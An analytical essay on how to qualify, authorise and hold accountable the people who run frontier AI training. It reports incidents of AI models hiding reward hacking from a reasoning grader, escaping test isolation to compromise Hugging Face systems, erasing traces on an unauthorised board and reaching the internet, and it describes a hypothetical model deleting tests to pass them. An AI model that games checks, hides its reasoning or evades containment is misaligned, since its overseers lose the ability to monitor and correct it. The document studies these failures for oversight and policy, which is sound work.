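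In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. xAI apologised and attributed the posts to an update to code that gave the bot instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, and xAI did not call it unauthorised. If reviewers approved it, they failed to foresee how Grok would behave, and someone trained to test instructions against hostile users might have caught the problem. Members of Congress then asked xAI which of the checks it had promised in May it had introduced (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

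### A misplaced penalty at Google

A mistake at Google affected no users but is better evidence about what engineers need to know. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for reward hacking, meant to discourage the model from taking shortcuts. The penalty accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

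A grader that can see this reasoning will lower the score when the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model can then earn a better score by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without writing about it, so training may strengthen either habit.

The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The training run was small and was not used in any model Google released. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion as the signs of hacking, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

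Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The comparison covers two runs, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models, but the direction is what one would expect from such a penalty.

A supervisor who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Google's staff discovered it wasn't when they went back to an existing run and compared the reasoning with the solutions. The water gauge at Three Mile Island misled the operators in a similar way.

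A better-qualified engineer might still have made the mistake. OpenAI researchers had reported the same effect in March 2025, so an examiner could reasonably have expected a candidate to know about it, but an engineer who understands the principle may still connect the grader to the wrong text. A second engineer who checked exactly what text the grader received would guard against that slip. Naval Reactors has a similar safeguard, in which a specialist has to concur before a change goes ahead.

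Examinations can cover only what people have already discovered. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because no test for it existed yet.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got past the controls isolating them. They compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the tests ran with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure the full risk, and that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. The main model was a research model OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026),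 a Japanese news report.

OpenAI's staff therefore had permission to run the test, and they deliberately reduced the safeguards for a sensible purpose. Reducing them also made the remaining protections, including the people watching, more important.

In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson (2026), who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, describes a series of incidents from May to July in which hundreds of AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Carson adds that the agents tried to erase the traces of their activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not know the board existed. But the AI auditor August (2026) writes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that teams inside the company had seen warning signs for weeks before any outsider learned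 of the intrusion.

Both accounts can be true, because people may notice odd behaviour in several places without realising it has one cause. Under Naval Reactors' system of event reports, an engineer who saw one strange message in May would have had to write it up, and someone at headquarters might have connected it with another.

On 4 July an internal service at OpenAI became unstable and stopped. The next day, staff began treating this as a security incident. OpenAI then paused its frontier models wherever a research job could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and checked each job before letting it resume.

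OpenAI had been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, mainly frontier reinforcement learning and its own employees' use of frontier models, but not every test or training run in which a model used tools. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune that reading agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier". He had good reason to be angry, but he has a point. If this was basic, OpenAI's engineers presumably knew how to do it, but the company had not made anyone responsible for doing it on every test and training run.

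The computing power needed for monitoring may be part of the explanation. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors, so a research manager with a fixed supply of chips would have to run fewer experiments. Carson suggests that people had also become lax about overseeing the training environment because OpenAI was using AI so heavily in its own research.

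### Two pauses and a halt order

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while staff tested smaller ones. The intrusion was one reason, and another was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework.

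Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival and the maker of the Claude models, had just come to a different conclusion. It pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

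The second pause began on 20 September, when an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to look at it three minutes later, and staff stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it looked for the cause and added two independent layers of protection.

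The monitoring and the person who responded were both quick. Under rules OpenAI had announced a month earlier, staff were expected to pause a job if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alarm about a critical boundary was false. If that rule covered this alarm, they took about five times as long as it allowed. The people on duty may not have understood what they were seeing, or they may have been waiting for somebody senior to agree. Better training would help in the first case, but in the second they would need clear authority to stop the job themselves.

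By November, OpenAI had Control Room, a system that can halt a model within 35 seconds. The halt is not immediate because the system briefly stores recent permission checks, and engineers are trying to remove this delay. Control Room acts in the equipment that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function into a program. Controls like this make an individual's competence matter less.

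It would have made little difference on 20 September, unless staff had spent much of those two and a half hours trying to make the job stop. Nearly all of that time passed before the halt, and 35 seconds is less than half a per cent of it. OpenAI has addressed that delay separately. If its monitors now detect that a model in training has reached the internet, they page the security staff and stop the job without needing a decision from anyone on duty. Someone still has to decide when the job may restart.

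Automatic stops work well for events that are easy to define. They are less useful when the evidence is ambiguous, as with the first messages on the agents' board, and a person has to judge whether odd behaviour matters. One engineer's decision may also affect a lot of activity at once. OpenAI mentions research in which 10,000 agents worked together on a famous maths problem. No watchstander could read what all of them were doing.

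### Who approves a change now

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that a model currently has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. The reviewers assess the safeguards as well as the model. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at any stage.

The reviews become more demanding as more people gain access. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust its training methods alone to prevent harm. Before employees can use a model in their daily work, staff test how it behaves and how easily they can monitor it, because it may then reach the company's messages, source code and internal systems. Outside testers also take part before OpenAI releases its most capable models.

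Employees who use Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, are generally expected to turn on a tool that checks Codex's actions and refers risky ones to them for approval. Each of these employees then has to judge whether the model should go ahead, and some may never have practised making that judgement.

The stage reviews also do not cover everything that happens within a stage. An engineer can change a grader in the middle of a research run, long before anyone considers letting employees use the model. OpenAI's proposed safety cases for training are meant to help by making one senior leader accountable for a run's safety case. The company calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

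OpenAI also assigns other responsibilities to particular posts. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that certain senior leaders, including the company's top lawyer and the heads of safety systems and information security, can propose changes to the framework, which the company reviews at least once a year. Employees, users and automated monitors can report a safety incident, and a response team then looks for the cause.

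Anthropic has gone further in giving one person a defined role. The 2025 versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* have a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to that officer. In May 2025 the company announced that two people had to authorise access to the weights of its most capable models. The rule's main purpose was to prevent theft, but it shows that an AI company can work under two-person control. The same rule for system prompts would have blocked the February and May edits to Grok, unless a second employee had joined in.

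Google's published policy relies more on committees. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, approve the response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. A council can bring in more kinds of expertise than one officer, but it also divides responsibility among its members, which Rickover distrusted.

None of these policies requires engineers to pass an examination before changing a training run. METR lists accountability as a common element of companies' safety policies, but uses the term to mean internal and external oversight of whether a company follows its policy. A company could meet that standard without testing the person who edits the grader.

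### What an examination could have fixed

Examinations deal with only one of the four kinds of failure in these incidents.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Closest example | Remedy most likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Someone does not know how to do the job safely | Google's misplaced penalty | Examination, and a check by a second qualified engineer |
| Authority | Someone can act without consent, or nobody on duty is clearly entitled to stop the job | The May edit to Grok | Software that demands two approvals, and a named person who may order a halt |
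| Incentive | People know the safer course but have a reason not to take it | OpenAI's partial monitoring, if cost was the reason | A safety budget and a decision-maker outside the project |
| Knowledge | Nobody yet understands the danger | The undetected ability of Gemini 3.1 Pro to control its reasoning | Research, new tests and reports of odd behaviour |

The categories overlap, and the Hugging Face intrusion probably involved all four. The companies' accounts are also open to doubt. If xAI's explanation of the May edit is correct, the edit was a failure of authority, but if a manager quietly asked for the change, it was a failure of incentive.

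Naval qualification covers more of the cases in the table than an examination alone would, because nobody may take a watch without it. A company that copied the written tests but left everyone's permissions unchanged would improve only competence. Restricting permissions would have helped more with Grok than written tests would have, even if the people who kept their permissions had never taken a test.

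Incentives are the hardest to change from inside a company. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. An engineer who halts a run imposes some of that disadvantage on their employer, and a well-trained engineer will know how much. Whether that engineer acts will depend partly on what has happened to colleagues who caused trouble over safety.

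### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

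The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. METR was one of two outside groups that had investigated the Hugging Face intrusion that summer. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

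OpenAI has good reason to control some information. Safety researchers may know its security weaknesses or details of unreleased models, and an employer can fairly dismiss someone who passes these on carelessly. But a company could also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of awkward critics. To tell which happened here, an outsider would need to see what the researchers sent, what the rules allowed at the time and how OpenAI had treated other people who broke them.

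Whichever account is right, their colleagues at OpenAI now have a reason to fear telling an outside evaluator about a worrying result. The company could reduce that fear by stating in advance what staff may tell evaluators, and by having someone outside the management chain review any dismissal that involves such contact.

OpenAI's dissent reports instead protect criticism that managers have asked for, so writing one carries little risk. The written dissents at Naval Reactors also stay within the organisation. Neither arrangement does much to help an employee who believes that the managers themselves are the problem. The former instructors at the Navy's Windsor prototype had congressional investigators to examine their allegations. Whether AI staff have a comparable outside body to turn to depends on the law.

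Three dismissals cannot show how OpenAI treats dissent in general. Better evidence would be for the company to publish how many dissent reports led to a change, and whether the people who wrote them were still employed and being promoted a few years later. An anonymous staff survey, run by an outside body before and after dismissals like these, would show whether people had become less willing to speak up.

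### The cases nobody has published

Grok's strange replies became public because anyone on X could read them. The other incidents happened inside companies, which largely chose what to disclose. August writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September, and that Anthropic had found intrusions of its own. Only a handful of these incidents have published details, and nobody outside the companies knows how typical those are.

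Smaller organisations may keep no records. August audited a university whose chatbot had been opening students' personal files that it did not need. The engineers had corrected the fault but kept no record of it, because no rule required one.

OpenAI appears often in these accounts partly because it has published more than its rivals, so the number of incidents is a poor guide to which company is the most careless. Under its disclosure policy, any employee can propose publishing an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. In one published case, a model in training took data from a government statistics site without authorisation. The policy is generous by industry standards, but the company still makes the final choice about what to publish.

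Outside investigators have worked within similar limits. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wrote an independent report on the Hugging Face intrusion, but Carson notes that OpenAI decided whether and when they could investigate and what they could examine. The congressional investigators who studied the Navy's prototype reactors chose which incident reports to read themselves. Amodei and Altman agreed in September to give independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. If that access includes the full log of incidents, evaluators could take a random sample and count how many incidents began with an engineer who did not understand the work and how many began with one who understood it but had nobody to ask.

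## Who answers for a frontier model under current laws and proposals

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and bars AI companies from retaliating against safety researchers who report what they believe is a catastrophic risk. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who writes graders may not be protected. The Act protects disclosures to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities and to people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the problem. It does not protect disclosures to METR or other private evaluators, so SB 53 alone would not protect an employee fired for talking to them.

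SB 53 gives these employees a right to speak, but it places the duty to keep a model safe on the company, not on them or any other individual. Most American and European AI law also places this duty on companies.

### California and New York

SB 53's main obligations apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the company decides whether to make a specific person responsible. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

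SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have placed more responsibility on individuals. Developers would have had to designate senior staff to ensure that employees and contractors followed the safety plan. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost. SB 53 left out both the designated senior staff and the signed statement.

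New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53. Large developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours and give the state the names of people it can contact. A contact must be able to answer inquiries, but does not have to understand the model or have the power to stop a training run. The company pays any penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

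### Competence rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal rule on competence, but the rule covers people who use AI systems, not those who build them. For instance, an employer that sorts job applications with a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The Act requires no examination, and the employer judges whether its own staff are competent. If it chooses badly, a regulator can fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

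This rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical trait. It does not require two people to agree to a change to a frontier model's weights.

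Companies that make general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, but the Act does not say who inside the company should do this. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance, asks companies to make suitable senior managers responsible for these risks. It also says that at least one executive who does not run research or products should monitor how the risks are handled. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused. The code would give investigators a named executive to start with, though nobody tests whether that person knows enough for the job.

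### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by the board.

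Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies also agreed to give their oversight staff enough power to keep models from breaking into other systems. The promise was sensible two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, but the reported terms set no qualification for these staff and no penalty for a company that ignores them. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission could in principle bring a deception case against a company that breaks a public promise, but Trump did not mention it when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse.

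The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path to self-regulation that left other questions open. In December, several of the same companies signed ten further principles in Britain after a meeting with King Charles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

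### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Congress was deadlocked over AI legislation when the companies went to the White House. The most detailed federal bill was the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. It would require large developers to publish risk frameworks, as SB 53 does, and to hire an outside auditor every year.

The bill does not require a developer's engineers to hold a licence or pass an examination. Its closest requirement is that the audit assess how the company designates and empowers the senior people responsible for carrying out its framework. An auditor could report that the responsible executive had no power to delay a release. But the bill sets no minimum standard for that executive, and the company could keep the same person in the job after such a report.

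The proposal would require more evidence of competence from the people who assess a training run than from the engineers who configure it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, the organisation would have to describe its assessors' technical qualifications. A lead partner would sign each report, certifying that it was accurate and that the organisation was qualified and free of conflicts of interest. The organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned the company and the company had failed to act.

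Individuals could go to prison only for wilfully breaching an order from the Secretary of Commerce that a company stop developing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would also bind anyone who knew about it and acted together with the company. An engineer who had read the order and restarted the training run anyway could face a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison, as could a vice-president who told the engineer to do it. An engineer who carelessly applied a penalty to the wrong text, as happened at Google, would have committed no offence.

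The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. States could not, for example, require a developer to obtain certification or other approval before training a model. It is unclear whether the bill would block a state licence for individual engineers, because it defines a developer as an entity that builds or owns models, but companies opposed to such a licence would argue that it does.

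| Law or commitment | Status in December 2026 | What it requires about people | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Internal governance, and an anonymous channel for staff reports | $1 million per violation, for the company |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Applies from January 2027 | Contacts for the state | $1 million, then $3 million, for the company |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | No named person, though the voluntary code asks for responsible executives | €15 million or 3% of turnover, for the company |
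| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Competent overseers with authority | €15 million or 3% of turnover, for the organisation using the system |
| Joint Commitment | Voluntary | Empowered oversight staff and a board committee | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Audit of senior staff's authority, and qualifications for outside assessors | $1 million a day for most company violations, and ten years' prison for wilfully breaching an emergency order |

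### Licences for AI engineers

The fullest proposal for an individual licence comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) would make it illegal to build AI without one. A body of AI engineers would decide who needed a licence and what degree, examination or experience it required, and would write binding codes of practice. Engineers who broke the codes could be fined, put on probation or stripped of their licence. Victims could sue the engineer for malpractice, as patients sue doctors. A longer version, *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025), applies the licence to commercial products. It gives the example of medical tools that developers rushed out during the Covid-19 pandemic with basic errors in their training or testing.

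This would cover far more people than the naval system does. An engineer who adapts a small model to read X-rays would probably need a licence, even though that engineer could not start a frontier training run. A licensing body could adopt a narrower definition, but Sharma leaves the definition to its members so they can change it as the technology changes.

Critics doubt that the field has standards firm enough to enforce. Sharma replies that professions begin with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later, and that many people now build models without understanding basic statistics. This reply is fair about statistics but less convincing about frontier models, because examiners may not yet know the models' worst dangers.

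Another objection is that executives, not engineers, decide what to build and when. Sharma answers that a licence gives engineers a reason to refuse. A hospital cannot order a surgeon to operate without sterile instruments, because the surgeon could lose the right to practise. An engineer could tell a manager that skipping a safety check would put the licence at risk, and any replacement the manager found would face the same risk. This works only if the professional code forbids the particular shortcut. An engineer who merely thinks a run should wait another week would have no rule to cite.

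Sharma would judge engineers accused of malpractice by the customary practice of their profession, because juries might otherwise treat every bad outcome as negligence. In ordinary negligence cases, a court can find that a whole industry has been careless. In 1932, for example, an American court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying reliable radios, although few tugs had them. A customary standard would make such a finding much harder. If none of the leading laboratories read the logs of every test, an engineer who failed to read them could defend this as normal practice.

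Engineers would rarely pay damages themselves. Sharma expects employers to buy the insurance, and California law already requires employers to cover most losses employees incur in doing their jobs. The threat of losing a licence would therefore probably affect an engineer's behaviour more than the threat of a lawsuit.

### The engineering society's position

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" should meet the same standards as licensed professional engineers. State boards set those standards, which are usually an accredited degree, two examinations and about four years of experience. The boards can also suspend or revoke a licence. A licensed engineer who puts a seal on the drawings for a bridge takes personal responsibility for them, much as a Naval Reactors engineer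 does by signing for a change.

It is hard to say which frontier models directly affect public safety, because the same model may help run a water plant and write birthday poems. NSPE's best answer is probably to license the person who approves the model for the water plant, since that person can examine a particular use. That would leave out the engineer who trained the model. The licensing boards also have no suitable exam for that engineer, since their one attempt to test software engineers drew only 81 people. NSPE replies in part that other technical staff should meet the same ethical standards, but meeting those standards would not show that they could recognise a faulty grader.

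### Liability for executives

Giorgos Tsetis, a founder of the hair-supplement company Nutrafol, has invested in Anthropic and xAI. In *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) wants executives to be personally accountable for releasing systems they know to be seriously dangerous, underfunding safety teams, ignoring those teams' warnings or hiding problems from regulators. He leaves legislators to decide whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

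He argues that company fines are too small to change behaviour, while an executive can make billions from a risky decision. His proposal avoids one difficulty with licensing engineers because it applies to the people who control budgets and release dates. He is also an investor who could lose money if the proposal slowed these companies down.

Liability that depends on knowledge gives executives a reason to avoid learning about problems. A chief executive who fears prosecution may prefer a short summary to a full report, or ask staff to discuss bad results only with lawyers. Tsetis says that the risk of personal liability instead led him to make sure he heard about problems early. But executives in his industry are subject to the food and drug law under which the supermarket president John Park was convicted. That law is stricter because prosecutors do not have to prove that an executive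 intended the violation, so the rule that worked for Tsetis may be stricter than the one he proposes for AI.

The law already holds AI leaders personally accountable in some ways, so Tsetis overstates the gap in writing that nothing yet does. An executive who commits fraud or deliberately helps someone break into a computer can go to prison. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors and officers must also make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's central risks. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors under this rule after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The case ended in 2021 with a $237.5 million settlement, which insurers paid to Boeing. The directors paid nothing, and the families of the dead had to bring separate claims.

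Victims of an AI accident would usually sue the company as well. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face intrusion. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot escape responsibility by saying that its agents acted on their own.

### Objections under American law

Congress could pass a law requiring AI engineers to hold federal licenses, as it has for airline pilots, ships' officers and civil reactor operators. No existing statute clearly gives an agency the power to require them, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. An agency that claimed this power under a general statute would probably lose in court.

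A state could act without Congress, but its licence would have limited reach. If California required a licence for anyone launching a training run from San Francisco, a company could move that work to Texas, and the chips might already be in a third state.

Free speech is a more basic difficulty, because much of an AI engineer's work is writing. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, but the court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place. Oregon's engineering board fined Mats Järlström $500 in 2017 after he publicised his calculations about traffic-light timing without an engineer's licence. A federal court ruled in 2018 that the state had violated his rights.

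Courts have been more willing to accept licences for services that people sell. In 2024 another appeals court let North Carolina require a surveyor's licence from a drone operator who wanted to sell maps with measurements. By that reasoning, a licence requirement for specific actions, such as launching a frontier training run or installing new weights in a public product, would be much easier to defend in court than one for writing or publishing machine-learning code. Sharma's phrase "build AI" could cover both, so the wording of the law would matter a great deal.

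The US Constitution entitles a licence-holder to notice and a hearing, but the hearing need not always come before a suspension. In a 1979 case about a racehorse trainer whose horse had failed a drug test, the Supreme Court accepted that New York could suspend a licence immediately if it held a prompt hearing afterwards. An agency that licensed engineers could probably do the same to one who had bypassed a safety control. Fining the engineer might take longer, because the Court held in 2024 that people have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks to fine them for fraud.

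### Who would control entry

Suppose the licensing body required anyone leading a frontier training run to have two years of supervised experience on one. Only a handful of companies could provide that experience, so a new company would have to hire its first qualified leader from a competitor. The rule might be justified on safety grounds, but it would also protect the companies whose engineers had written it.

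Practising dentists made up most of North Carolina's dental board, which sent letters ordering non-dentists to stop offering cheap teeth whitening. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such a board can face antitrust action unless the state actively supervises it. A federal board of AI engineers would need supervision too. The Court decided in 1936 that Congress could not let most coal producers set binding wages for the rest, but in 2025 it allowed the Federal Communications Commission to rely on a private company that had no final say. AI engineers could therefore draft an examination, but a public agency should decide whether to adopt it.

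Sharma admits that licensing can become protectionist, but argues that company licences are worse than personal ones, because an engineer who leaves a large company can keep a personal licence and show it to investors. Personal licensing would therefore harm competition less than company licensing, but it would not help new companies much, because a company that cannot raise billions of dollars for chips will not train a frontier model, however many licensed engineers it hires.

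Incumbents would have less influence if former employees, university researchers and government engineers outnumbered current company staff on the body. The body could also accept experience on smaller training runs. Neither measure would be easy at first, because most people who understand frontier training work for the companies that do it, and few are likely to leave for a government salary.

### Examiners inside the company

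A government could instead put its own people inside each company, without licensing anyone who worked there. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the campaign group that Carson runs, describes this arrangement in a scenario about an imaginary developer called Unicorn. Federal examiners work alongside Unicorn's staff and have known about its newest model for months. Unicorn notifies the government through the examiners 45 days before it plans to use the model internally.

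A separate team from a national laboratory then visits to test the model. Its members specialise in particular risks and test for them at every covered developer, so they can compare models across companies. The laboratory has special authority over hiring and pay to help it compete for experts. The visiting specialists add knowledge of the whole industry to the resident examiners' close knowledge of Unicorn, and they have less reason than the residents to be loyal to the people they are examining.

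The arrangement would also allow earlier scrutiny. An inspector who first sees a model shortly before release cannot easily find out how someone changed a grader three months earlier. A resident examiner could ask to see the change while the engineer who made it still remembered the reason for it.

Banks and nuclear plants have had resident examiners for years, with mixed results. Dozens of federal examiners worked at JPMorgan in 2012, but none worked in its investment office, which lost about $6 billion on trades that year. Resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant did not prevent acid from eating through the reactor lid. The NRC normally moves its resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most, partly to keep them from becoming too close to the staff.

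Examiners at an AI company would therefore need access to the teams that train models, not just to the legal department, and enough knowledge to recognise a suspicious change. If they could only send reports to Washington, they would have less authority than the Navy's field representatives, who can stop unsafe work on the spot.

Companies could object that permanent inspection exposes trade secrets and violates the constitutional limit on searches. The Supreme Court has allowed routine inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, but in 2015 it warned against adding to the list casually. Congress could reduce the risk by giving companies a quick way to challenge a demand before a neutral judge. That would protect a company from an unreasonable search but could delay an examiner who needed to see a training run in progress.

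## A worked design for qualifying and staffing a frontier training run

Suppose an AI company is about to start a six-week reinforcement learning run on its largest model. The model will attempt programming tasks day and night in isolated computing environments, called sandboxes, with no live internet access. AI agents will do much of the routine engineering, and a senior leader has signed the safety case. The company still has to decide who will be on duty overnight and what that person is allowed to do.

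The company and its time limits, prices and test results are invented. Its posts follow naval practice, with changes to address the kinds of failure that occurred at xAI, Google and OpenAI.

### Three watchstations

Three people work each eight-hour shift. The run supervisor is in charge, like the Engineering Officer of the Watch on a submarine. The training operator keeps the job running. The safety monitor watches the model for misbehaviour and is not responsible for the run's progress.

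| | Run supervisor | Training operator | Safety monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Start, pause and resume the run within its approved settings | Replace failed machines, restore saved weights, adjust settings within approved limits | Read any log or transcript, send test alerts |
| Required knowledge | The safety case, the meaning of each alarm, whom to call | How the job saves its work, restarts and fails | How models exploit graders, leave out reasoning and escape from sandboxes |
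| Drills | Conflicting reports from the other two posts | A halt by the backup method, a damaged copy of the weights | A simulated escape, a faulty grader, a monitor that has stopped sending data |
| Log entries | Each order and the reason for it | Each command, including those an agent issued | Each alert, the evidence read and the reason for any dismissal |
| Authority to halt | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the supervisor cannot overrule it |

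None of them can change the rewards, the data or what the model can access. Software enforces this restriction because a written review process did not stop the May edit to Grok.

Any watchstander can halt the run without asking, but the supervisor can restart it only if the safety monitor agrees. After a suspected escape, the senior leader and the head of safety must also agree. The safety monitor reports to the head of safety, who has no deadline to meet for this run. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes similar arrangements for an imagined government AI programme. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and the team estimating the risks would be separate from the people managing them.

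The leaders should write down the conditions for a restart before they need them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had to set such conditions for its own work in 2026, after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designed the tests.

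In the hypothetical run, the safety monitor has ten minutes to explain a serious alert. If the monitor can't, the supervisor halts the run, and if nobody acknowledges the alert, the software halts it. OpenAI's guidelines include a similar automatic pause for unanswered alerts, according to 卜.

Suppose an alert at 3:10 flags an unusual network request from one sandbox. The safety monitor opens the transcript and finds that the model was installing a software package, which is normal, but from an address that nobody on the watch recognises. At 3:20 the monitor still cannot tell whether the request is harmless, so the supervisor halts the run. The log records what the monitor read and what remained unclear. If the address turns out to belong to an internal server, the crew has lost some time but learned that a harmless request can trigger this alert.

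Such halts are affordable. If the run uses 50,000 chips at $3 an hour each, a half-hour halt costs $75,000. One false alarm a day would cost about $3.2 million over six weeks, or 2 per cent of the $151 million spent on computing. A halted training run mostly loses time and the work done since it last saved the weights, whereas a submarine crew that shuts down its reactor may lose the power it needs to reach the surface.

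The crew also has to know that the halt works. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a kill switch failed in the September escape. The failure may explain part of the two and a half hours that passed before staff stopped the job. A drill on a screen would not reveal a broken switch, so even with a faster system such as OpenAI's Control Room, the operator on the invented run would halt the real job by the backup method every two weeks.

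### One reward change from draft to decision

A separate change approver decides on changes to rewards, data or access. The approver is a senior engineer from outside the run's team who has signature authority and whose bonus does not depend on the run's schedule.

On Monday morning, the safety monitor's log shows that the model has been passing some programming tasks by deleting the tests it fails. The approver immediately suspends those tasks so that the run stops rewarding this behavior, as Naval Reactors might restrict suspect equipment. An engineer then drafts a correction that would deduct a point whenever the model edits a test file.

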